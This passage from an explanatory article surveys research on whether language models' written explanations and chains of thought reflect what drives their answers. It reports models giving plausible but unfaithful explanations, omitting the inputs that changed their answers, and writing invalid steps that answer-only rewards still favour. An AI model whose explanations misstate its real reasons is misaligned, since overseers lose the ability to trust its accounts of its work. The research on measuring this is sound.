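Attention lets the network look back at individual words of the two sentences while it writes. The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs and gave partial credit. For the answer-first model, they counted only the 80 pairs it answered correctly.

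The models that explained first were about two percentage points less accurate than the model that answered first, but they gave better explanations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers picked the answer-first model for its accuracy and the explanation-first models for how well they predicted the words of human explanations.

In the explanation-first models, a separate network chose the answer from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues argued that when such a model is right, we can be more confident that it is right for the right reasons. The explanation does determine the answer in this design, but that doesn't show what led the first network to write the explanation. That network might recognise a contradiction from the word "sleeping" and then write an explanation to match.

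Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, similarly argue that a network has to choose an answer, at least implicitly, before it can write a reason for it. They also found that explaining before answering worked badly on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. A separate network that saw only the explanation and the answer choices picked the right answer 62% of the time when one model had produced the answer and explanation together, and 53% when the explanation came from a model that had never trained on answers. Even human explanations left out information that was in the question, since accuracy with them rose from 85% to 90% when the question was included.

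### Contradictory explanations

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for cases where the explanation-first model with attention would contradict itself. Their search had four steps:

1. They took an explanation that the model had written for a test pair.
2. They turned it into a contradictory statement, for example by deleting "not" or by changing "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" to "Eat implies sleep".
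3. A second network, trained to work backwards from explanations, proposed a new second sentence that might lead the model to write that statement.
4. They gave the new pair to the original model and checked whether it wrote exactly the contradictory statement.

In one case, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model labeled it as implied by the first and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", the model labeled it a contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside".

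The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct contradictions. The researchers judged that 82 of a sample of 100 involved realistic sentences, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.5% of the test pairs. The true number could be higher, because the search counted only exact matches. But the researchers found no contradictions when they searched by hand, so an ordinary user might rarely notice one.

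These contradictions show that the model doesn't hold "snowboarding is done outside" as a reason in the sense of Sellars and Brandom, because someone who held it would apply it to both sentences. They don't prove that the explanations were unfaithful, as Camburu and colleagues point out. The model may have treated snowboarding as an outdoor activity in one case and not in the other, and in this design the false explanation did determine the answer.

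### The explanation is a second label

The main objection to the method is that a human explanation is just another label. The model learns one mapping from cases to answers and another from cases to the explanations people write, and nothing in the loss requires those explanations to match how the model reached its answers.

A small version of the benefit example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are four training cases, all men who meet the other four conditions:

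| Age | Savings | Answer | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | £4,000 | Refuse | "You are under 65." |
| 50 | £9,000 | Refuse | "You are under 65." |
| 70 | £5,000 | Refuse | "Your savings exceed £3,000." |
| 68 | £1,000 | Grant | "You meet every condition." |

One part of the model could learn to refuse anyone with more than £3,000. Another part could learn to write "You are under 65" for any man below that age, and otherwise to write about his savings. Both parts would produce the correct output in all four cases. Once the model assigns these outputs probability 1, both terms of the loss are zero, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Yet the model would refuse the 63-year-old because of his savings while giving his age as the reason.

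As before, lowering his savings to £1,000 would expose the fault, because the model would approve his application and still write "You are under 65." But if the explaining part also sees the answer, as it does in most answer-first models, it could learn to write "You meet every condition" after every approval. The letter would then look consistent, and the fault would be harder to notice.

*e-SNLI*'s networks were small by today's standards, but a larger model doesn't remove the problem. *WT5?!* (2020) describes an 11-billion-weight model that often matched people at both answering and explaining, but warns that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

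### Do shared weights connect them?

One reply is that the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. If explaining the answer requires the network to work out whether the man is old enough, it might also use that result to choose the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a large network could also learn the two tasks separately, so they tested how closely the tasks were connected. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a language model with 220 million weights, to give both an answer and an explanation.

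In the first test, researchers added random noise to the model's internal codes for the input words. If answers and explanations depended on different things, one might fail at a much lower noise level than the other. On the questions about everyday life, both withstood small amounts of noise and failed at about the same level. This is fairly weak evidence of a connection, because enough noise makes any input unreadable, and two unrelated networks might also have failed at similar levels.

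The second test compared which input words mattered for the answer and which mattered for the explanation. The researchers estimated each word's importance from how much a tiny change to the model's internal representation of that word would affect the output. They then hid the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of the words and retrained the model. Hiding words that mattered for explanations lowered the accuracy of the answers more than hiding random words did. Hiding words that mattered for answers also made the explanations worse.

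This test could detect the split in the four-applicant example, because hiding the savings would ruin the answers but leave "You are under 65" unchanged. However, a model passes if the overlap is greater than for random words, and some words, such as the subject of a sentence, probably matter for almost any task. Wiegreffe and colleagues say that a faithful model must pass both tests, but that passing them does not prove a model faithful.

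In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test on the same kind of T5 model. They inserted words into an input until the answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of those words. In one case, the model had to compare a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model's answer changed to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

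On the *e-SNLI* data, the explanation left out the inserted words in 41–60% of the cases where they had changed the answer, depending on the model and the method of choosing words. On two tests of common sense, the figures were 67–88%. The researchers found at least one such failure for up to 37% of all *e-SNLI* test cases and up to 59% on one of the common-sense tests. These figures don't estimate how often explanations fail in normal use, because the researchers tried many insertions for each case. An inserted word might also change the answer indirectly, by making the model focus on a different word that the explanation does mention. Atanasova and colleagues assume this is rare but did not check.

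Some models used one network for both answering and explaining, and others used separate networks. Some wrote explanations with the answer in view, and others without it. No design was consistently more faithful, and neither sharing weights nor explaining first solved the problem. Explaining first may have failed because the network that chose the answer could read the original sentences as well as the explanation.

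### Explanations that give away the answer

One way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer. But an explanation can reveal the answer without giving much of a reason, a problem that Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model chose "exhaustion" and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer could pick "exhaustion" from that sentence without reading the question.

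Good explanations leak the answer too. An applicant who is told "You are under 65" can infer that the answer is a refusal. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the human explanations in *e-SNLI* leak the answer, as do 85% of those for the questions about everyday life. They therefore measured the benefit of leaking and non-leaking explanations separately.

The observer in their experiments was another T5 model, which they trained to predict the first model's answers. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Let $G$ be the observer's accuracy when it sees the case and the explanation, minus its accuracy when it sees only the case. The adjusted score is

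$$\text{LAS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}}+G_{\text{not leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. In those 80 cases, the observer predicts 60 answers correctly without the explanations and all 80 with them, a gain of 25 percentage points. In the other 20, it predicts 14 correctly without the explanations and 11 with them, a loss of 15 points. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 91%, but the adjusted score is only 5 points because the explanations that don't leak are misleading.

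The scores, in percentage points, were:

| Source of the explanations | Sentence pairs | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| One network, answer in view | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| One network, answer not in view | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| Separate networks, explanation first | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Separate networks, one explanation per possible answer | 6.7 | 10.3 |

With explanations from the single network that saw its own answer, the observer predicted 99.97% of the answers on sentence pairs, but the adjusted score was only 4.3, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

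The most successful model wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, so it could produce justifications for answers it then rejected. Its explanations helped the observer about as much as human ones did.

When crowd workers rated explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked, or gave away, the answer. An engineer who selected explanations by their ratings might therefore be selecting partly for leakage. Hase and colleagues tried training models to help the observer while penalising leakage. In one case this reduced leakage from 86% to 75%, but with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four adjusted scores changed significantly.

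The adjusted score can reveal some unfaithful explanations. If the benefits model approves a 63-year-old's application and writes "You are under 65", the observer will wrongly predict a refusal. But if the model writes "You meet every condition" after every approval, the observer will predict correctly, and the score won't reveal that age had no effect on the decision.

### Does the objection apply to newer models?

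Researchers still fine-tune language models on human answers and explanations, as in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025), which tests such models on unfamiliar data sets. Many newer experiments train on worked solutions or chains of thought, which are longer explanations that come before the answer. Another model or a computer program often writes them.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that the objection also applies to this kind of training. They trained small language models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, such as working out the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees. A program can check each step of the written solution, including whether it uses the right quantities.

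Some models trained on solutions to completely different problems. They learned to write irrelevant solutions, none of which passed the check, but still answered about 82% of ordinary test problems correctly. They got nearly all problems with up to four operations right, so they must have worked out those answers without relying on the solutions they wrote first.

Their accuracy fell to 20% on problems with 15 operations and to 16–17% on problems longer than those they had trained on, where always answering "0" would have scored about 15%. Models trained on correct solutions got 58% of the hardest problems right, so a written solution does seem to help when a problem is too long to solve without one.

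However, a solution can help without being valid. Models trained on solutions with 10% of the text shuffled did as well on the hardest problems as those trained on clean text, although none of their solutions passed the check. With 30% shuffled, accuracy on those problems fell to 28%. Even models trained only on correct solutions wrote invalid ones for 31.6% of the hardest problems they answered correctly. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and form but used the wrong quantities, which a person skimming could easily miss.

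Puduppully and colleagues note that they measured validity, not faithfulness. An invalid solution might accurately record a mistake that didn't affect the answer, but a solution to a different problem can't explain how the model solved the one it was given.

Experiments on language models already trained on ordinary text support the same conclusion. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on questions with either correct or incorrect intermediate steps. Incorrect steps gave the most accurate answers on one of three tests, correct steps on another, and no steps on the third. The models often gave correct answers with incorrect steps.

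*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) studied a medical model before and after it was trained on another model's chains of thought. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of reasoning steps that were wrong, excluding uncertain ones, rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Keeping only chains of thought with correct answers would not have removed these extra errors.

Engineers can try to fix this by adding a term to the loss. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) had models include specific claims in their explanations that a program could check. They also trained a small extra component to predict the program's verdict from a model's activations as it wrote. This made it possible to read the verdict from the activations, but in a test on computer code, the models surrounded correct checkable claims with fluent explanations of unrelated algorithms.

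*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence that models' explanations are often informative. A second model tried to predict the answers of various language models, with and without their explanations. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is consistent with the objection that training on human explanations doesn't guarantee that a model's explanations match its reasons. A model that weighs the same facts as people do can describe itself accurately by repeating what people say. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when the model relies on something no annotator would think to mention, such as the office that sent the form.

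Training a model directly for faithfulness would require explanations that fit that particular model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that nobody can write these once and reuse them, because two models may give the same answer for different reasons and a model's reasons may change as it trains. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces human explanations with ones built from the words that seem to have influenced the model's own answer. The paper calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because its method only estimates each word's influence.

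## Does learning to give reasons change the answers a model learns?

Training on reasons can change a model's answers by ruling out wrong rules that fit the labels, and by breaking a hard problem into steps that are each easy to learn. Both can happen whether or not the reasons the model gives are faithful.

The mixed-failure benefit data show how reasons might rule out a wrong rule. A network trained only on grants and refusals can ignore age and distance and still get all but about six of 2,400 cases right. Suppose each refusal also listed every condition the applicant failed. Age would appear in about 820 of the 1,200 refusals, and a network that ignored age couldn't predict which ones. The longer labels would therefore push the network to work out whether each applicant is old enough, though it might not use the result in its decision.

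### Explanations that decide between rules

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether learning to give reasons changes an agent's decisions. They trained agents (programs that act in an environment) by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward. Each agent moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as a green object among three purple ones. Other features came in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so the agent had to compare all four objects.

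Some agents also had to predict sentences that a program generated. When an agent was next to an object, the sentence might be "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent made a choice, it might be "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agents never received these sentences as inputs, so they could take the test without them. The parts of the network that wrote the sentences and chose the actions read from the same memory.

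The agents chose correctly this often:

| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flat room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Three-dimensional room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Finding the relevant feature, easy version | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Finding the relevant feature, hard version | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Guessing would score 25%. In the flat room, the agents without explanations learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, so they mostly succeeded when one of those mattered. They hardly learned to use shape or texture.

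In the last two tasks, only one kind of feature counted in each episode, and the agent had three practice rounds to find out which. In each round, it could change one object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing a newly unique object earned a reward. In a fourth round, worth ten times as much, it had to use what it had found out. The explanations given in training named the feature that counted, but during testing the agent had to discover it by experiment.

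Another experiment tested whether explanations can determine which of several equally well-fitting rules an agent learns. During training, the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three. In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations chose the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. When the training explanations mentioned only colour, agents chose the unique colour 95.5% of the time. The equivalent figures were 87.5% for shape and 86.2% for texture.

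The rewards were the same in every condition, so the explanations must have made the difference. There were only three training runs per condition, but the effect is large. A network can keep its explanations separate from its decisions, as in the example with four applicants, but these networks mostly didn't. A likely reason is that learning to predict "horizontal-striped" made texture easy to read from the shared memory, and the part that chose the actions then used it. Consistent with this, the agents learned to predict the sentences well before they mastered the task. Agents that had to reconstruct the whole image still did poorly without explanations, even though an image contains far more detail than a sentence, so extra information was not enough by itself.

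Like single-failure training data, this remedy requires someone to already know the right rule. Nothing else in the training rooms favoured shape over colour, so the agents would probably have followed an explanation just as readily if it had named the wrong feature.

### When explanations did not help

Lampinen and colleagues also found several conditions in which explanations did not help or did harm. Agents that received the sentences as inputs did no better than agents without them. If the agents also had to predict the sentences, receiving them did harm, presumably because an agent could copy the sentence without learning anything about the objects. Sentences picked at random from other rooms did not help. When the sentences described the right room but ignored what the agent was doing, agents learned the basic task slowly and did not learn the experimental tasks. When only position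 and colour mattered, agents learned just as quickly without explanations.

Other researchers have found no benefit. According to Lampinen and colleagues, Hase and Bansal (2021) saw no improvement on language tasks when models had to predict explanations, although retrieving relevant explanations did help. Tulli and colleagues (2020) found no improvement in a simple symbolic environment, perhaps because their explanations didn't describe the structure of the task. In *e-SNLI*, training a model to explain its answers after giving them did not change its accuracy.

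However, a model could switch from a shortcut to the right rule without scoring any higher on an ordinary test, so an unchanged score does not prove that its rule stayed the same. Lampinen and colleagues had to build test rooms that separated the three features to see which rule their agents had learned.

### Parity as one answer or as running totals

The second way in which reasons can help applies even when there is no tempting wrong rule. The standard example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Take the string 10110010, which has four ones. A model could give the answer "even" at once, or it could first write a running total, with 1 for odd and 0 for even:

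| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each total depends only on the previous total and the next bit. The total stays the same if the bit is 0 and flips if the bit is 1. This rule has four cases and is the same at every step, however long the string is.

Without the totals, the model has to account for all eight bits at once, because changing any one of them changes the answer. A rule that uses only seven does no better than guessing. Gradient descent depends on small improvements. A network can learn the benefit rule one condition at a time because each condition improves its score a little, but with parity its score doesn't improve until it accounts for every bit.

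The problem is harder still if only some of the bits count and the model isn't told which. With 50 bits, there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 of them. Any two of the resulting rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so the accuracy of a wrong subset gives no clue to which subset is right. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain that the gradient barely depends on which subset is correct. The difference in gradient between subsets shrinks exponentially as the strings get longer, and small errors in the calculation hide it.

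Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that intermediate labels remove the difficulty of learning parity. Their recurrent network had to learn the parity of a hidden subset of half the bits in a string. The labels gave it the parity of each pair of bits in the subset, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the answer. The number of training updates needed grows polynomially with the length of the string if the network gets these labels, but exponentially if it doesn't.

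During training, the network always sees the correct earlier steps, but in use it has to build on its own steps, which may contain mistakes. Wies and colleagues showed that the probability of a wrong answer in use is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. With 50 steps that each go wrong 0.1% of the time, at most 5% of the answers are wrong.

Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified transformer can learn the task in a single update if its training data includes the intermediate steps. But they built in a function that computes the parity of two selected bits, so the network only had to learn which positions to combine.

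The proofs about hidden subsets don't settle whether the plain version, in which every bit counts, is also hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that it is, at least for networks with one hidden layer trained by a slightly noisy form of gradient descent. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for transformers that learn this version with a chain of thought, and a much weaker one for those that learn it without.

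The answers contain enough information to identify the hidden subset, but training by gradient descent can't make use of it. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the subset from roughly as many examples as there are bits.

### How many examples does a learner need?

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, developed a more general theory of what the steps contribute. It makes four main assumptions:

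- A single rule produces every step from the text so far, just as a language model uses the same weights for every word.
- The true rule is among those that the learner considers, and the data contain no mistakes.
- Each chain has the same number of steps, $T$, and the last step is the answer.
- The test cases come from the same source as the training cases, and only the answer counts.

The theory compares a learner trained on whole chains with one trained only on questions and answers. The number of examples each needs depends on how flexible the candidate rules are, which the theory measures by their VC dimension, $d$. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the candidate rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Rules of the form "refuse anyone below a certain age" have a VC dimension of 1. They can refuse or accept any one applicant, but none can refuse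 a 60-year-old and accept a 50-year-old.

Roughly speaking, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of ways in which the candidate rules could behave on them. If the learner sees the chains, $m$ examples contain $mT$ separate steps, and the rules can behave on these in at most

$$\left(\frac{e\,m\,T}{d}\right)^{d}$$

ways. If the chains are hidden, each question could have led to as many as $2^T$ different texts along the way, so $2^T$ replaces $T$ in the formula. Taking logarithms gives a term of about $d\log T$ with the chains and $dT$ without them. For a chain of 1,000 steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 10, compared with 1,000 for $T$ itself.

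Joshi and colleagues proved that for some sets of rules, a learner without the chains needs a number of examples proportional to $T$. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, sharpened both results for chains of bits. They showed that the number of examples needn't grow with $T$ when the learner has the chains, but that otherwise almost any rate of growth between none and proportional is possible, depending on the rules. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, achieved the best possible result for such chains with a simple method that trains several models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each step. With this method, learning a long chain takes about as many examples as learning one step.

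The steps also save computation, and Joshi and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest advantage of having them. They studied rules that output 1 if a weighted sum of the last few bits is high enough. When the training examples include the steps, linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds a suitable rule. If the steps are hidden, no efficient method can reliably do better than guessing, assuming that certain problems behind modern encryption are as hard as experts believe. The researchers don't know whether hiding the steps also increases the number of examples needed to learn these rules.

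The theory applies best to the running totals, because the steps in the data are exactly the ones that produce the answer. Human explanations rarely meet that standard. The explanation "You are under 65" leaves out how the clerk checked the man's age, and a doctor's note may leave out most of what led to the diagnosis.

### Grading the answer or grading the steps

Engineers can also let a model write its own steps and reward it for either a correct final answer or correct steps. Checking the answer is easy, but checking every step usually takes a person who understands the problem. If a model makes two mistakes in its running totals for parity, the second cancels the first and the final answer is correct. Grading only the answer therefore rewards a solution that grading every step would not.

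In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They trained a language model with 70 billion weights on school maths problems. One version started from five worked examples, then learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions that people had written, which the researchers count as supervising the steps.

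They also trained checkers, which are models that score solutions. An answer-trained checker learned from whether solutions ended in the right answer, and a step-trained checker learned from people's marks on individual steps. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a checker determined which one to use. People then looked for faulty steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each system:

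| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Answer-trained checker | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained checker | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained checker | 14.1% | 3.5% |

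The two kinds of training gave similar answers, but answer grading led to more faulty steps. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right total for two days.

The percentages of faulty steps are rough, because the two people who judged each solution often disagreed. In the first row, the figure is 7.9% if both had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough. In the second row, the corresponding figures are 4.8% and 18.0%. Grading was also not the only difference between the versions, since one had thousands of human solutions to copy.

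The answer-trained checker's scores agreed with people's marks on the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the checker than working out the answer. When they rewarded the first version for high scores from such a checker, instead of for right answers, the share of correct answers with faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in maths a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

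### Why answer grading can still teach good steps

Answer grading has since become central to training reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. A model first learns to continue text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it, usually for correct answers.

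One study used parity to examine why reinforcement learning helps after a model has trained on a mix of examples with and without reasons. It trained a transformer on strings of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples included the running totals, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than 12 million examples, the model's accuracy was still about 50% when it always chose the most likely next symbol. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%, and the model began to write out all the totals.

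The transformer had in fact learned both kinds of example. When it sampled its outputs at random, it wrote the totals a quarter of the time and was then right, and otherwise it guessed. Suppose that it now imitates only those of its outputs that end in the right answer. All of the long outputs pass this filter, but only half of the short ones do. If $p$ is the share of long outputs before a round of training, the share afterwards is

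$$\frac{p}{p+\frac{1}{2}(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The share rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73% over three rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues found that a model that always picks the most likely symbol writes the totals once the share reaches about a third, so one round would be enough in this simplified calculation.

The reward never depended on the steps, but it favoured a method the model had already learned from worked examples, and without those examples there would have been no good method to favour. The researchers proved that the approach works for a simplified model as long as the worked examples are not exponentially rare, although the reward in their proof checks the whole chain. They saw similar behaviour in a Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary maths problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a related result for following a path through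 a network of links, and that result also depends on having the right training data.

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of training. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives the model most of a worked solution and has it write the rest. The given part then gets shorter until the model writes the whole solution itself.

These results explain how answer grading can produce good steps, but this grading also rewards bad steps whenever they lead to the right answer. Bad steps rarely do so when the answer is a number such as 12, but they often do when there are only two possible answers. In the benefits office, any chain of thought that ends in "refused" would earn the full reward for the 63-year-old man with £4,000 in savings, even if one of its steps was that he was unmarried.

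### Better answers and faithful steps

Grading every step would catch the false claim about his marriage, but it wouldn't show that the remaining steps were faithful. Uesato and colleagues caution that the written steps may not reflect the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in its activations.

We can test whether the model uses the running totals it writes by changing one of them. In the string 10110010, the total after three bits is 0. If we change that total to 1 and let the model continue, a model that relies on its totals will end with "odd", although the string has four ones. A model that works out the answer separately will still output "even".

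A model can pass this kind of test and still leave out something that affected its answer. Suppose the benefits model makes more accurate decisions because it checks all six conditions in writing, but it has also learned that applications from the northern office usually fail. When a contribution record is hard to read, the model might write "three payments" if the application comes from the northern office and "four" if the same record comes from the southern office. The written steps would determine the decision in both cases without mentioning the office.

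## Do the explanations that models give match what drives their answers?

Models' explanations match what drives their answers often enough to be useful, but not reliably. Someone who reads a current language model's explanation can usually predict its other answers better than someone who doesn't. But models also leave out hints that decided their answers and sometimes describe a method they didn't use.

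Researchers test a model's explanation by changing the input and checking whether the explanation fits what happens to the answer. They can't compare the explanation directly with what drives the answer, because nobody can work that out by reading the model's billions of weights.

### Adding a word to the question

In the insertion test, researchers add a word or phrase to a question and record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the addition. Atanasova and colleagues used this test on models trained on human explanations. Cheah and colleagues illustrate it with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. The researchers then write that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Only the added word differs between the two questions,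 so it caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a model with 72 billion weights. One text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the model had to decide whether the man was outdoors. The model was almost certain that the text left this open, and explained that he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave a probability of 93.8% that the text implied he was outdoors. Its new explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, which was also true in the original text. In another example, the word "exultantly" changed the model's answer, and the explanation mentioned that word.

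Atanasova and colleagues looked only at insertions that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score on their version by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues' Phi-CCT score closes this loophole by also counting the insertions that made no difference. It is the correlation, over a whole data set, between whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. Every insertion falls into one of four cells:

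| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | $a$ | $b$ |
| Answer unchanged | $c$ | $d$ |

The score is then

$$\text{Phi-CCT}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose researchers make 1,000 insertions and 100 of them change the answer. Five imaginary models would score as follows:

| What the model mentions | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
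| Exactly the insertions that mattered | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 1 |
| 60% of those that mattered, 10% of the rest | 60 | 40 | 90 | 810 | 0.42 |
| Every insertion | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| No insertion | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Half of them, at random | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 | 0 |

In the last three rows, $ad$ equals $bc$, because the mentions carry no information about which insertions mattered. (For a model that mentions everything or nothing, the formula strictly gives 0/0, which Cheah and colleagues count as zero.)

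A weakness of the score is that it depends on how often insertions change the answer. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, which rarely do. On one data set, only 1.4% of insertions changed the 72-billion-weight model's choice. If the model in the second row mentioned relevant and irrelevant insertions at the same rates, but only 14 of the 1,000 insertions changed its answer, its score would fall from 0.42 to 0.19. When changes are rare, mentioning irrelevant words lowers the score more than leaving out relevant ones, so short explanations score better. The researchers therefore proposed a second score that doesn't depend on how rare the changes are. It compares how often a model mentions relevant and irrelevant insertions when asked for explanations of different lengths.

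Rare changes can also make a model look better than it is. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that subtracts from 100% the share of all cases that have an unmentioned change. With 14 changes in 1,000 cases, a model that mentioned none of them would still score 98.6%.

An older version of Phi-CCT, from *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), measured how far the model's probabilities moved instead of whether its answer changed. Siegel and colleagues found that the simpler Phi-CCT reproduces most of the variation in the older score. Phi-CCT also works on commercial models whose developers don't release the probabilities.

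They tested 75 models from 13 families and found that larger and more accurate models did better on every score. Smaller models can score near zero, as Cheah and colleagues found for two models with 8 billion weights before training them to do better.

A high score is still limited evidence of faithfulness. The test counts a mention whenever the inserted word appears in the explanation, even if the explanation doesn't say that the word mattered. It also covers only the words that researchers insert, so an explanation could mention "secretly" at the right times and still be wrong about how every fact in the original question affected the answer.

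### Predicting the model's next answer

The prediction test covers those facts too. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts how the model will answer a similar question. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it.

Suppose the benefits model has refused the 63-year-old man with £4,000 in savings, and the observer must predict what it would decide if he had £1,000. The explanation "Your savings exceed £3,000" suggests that the model would now approve him, while "You are under 65" suggests another refusal. If savings drove the original refusal, the explanation about savings helps the observer and the one about age misleads them.

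In Hase and colleagues' experiments on leakage, the observer predicted the same answer that the explanation supported, so an explanation could help just by revealing the answer. Here the observer already knows that answer and has to predict a different one.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues measure the benefit with normalized simulatability gain (NSG). "Simulatability" means how well an observer can predict the model. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ the accuracy with them, then

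$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the largest improvement possible. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative score means that they did harm. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{0.8205-0.7250}{1-0.7250}=\frac{0.0955}{0.2750}\approx 0.347$$

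In 1,000 predictions, the observer would make about 275 mistakes without the explanations and 180 with them.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven data sets. In six, the model made a yes-or-no judgement about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. The seventh consisted of driving dilemmas. The researchers mostly paired real records that differed in one or two facts, rather than inserting random words. Five other language models acted as observers, and the researchers averaged their results.

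Explanations helped observers predict the behavior of all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose steadily with size, from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest. Commercial models showed no such trend. For example, the gain was 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Size therefore seems to matter mainly for weak models, whereas Siegel and colleagues had found steady improvement with size.

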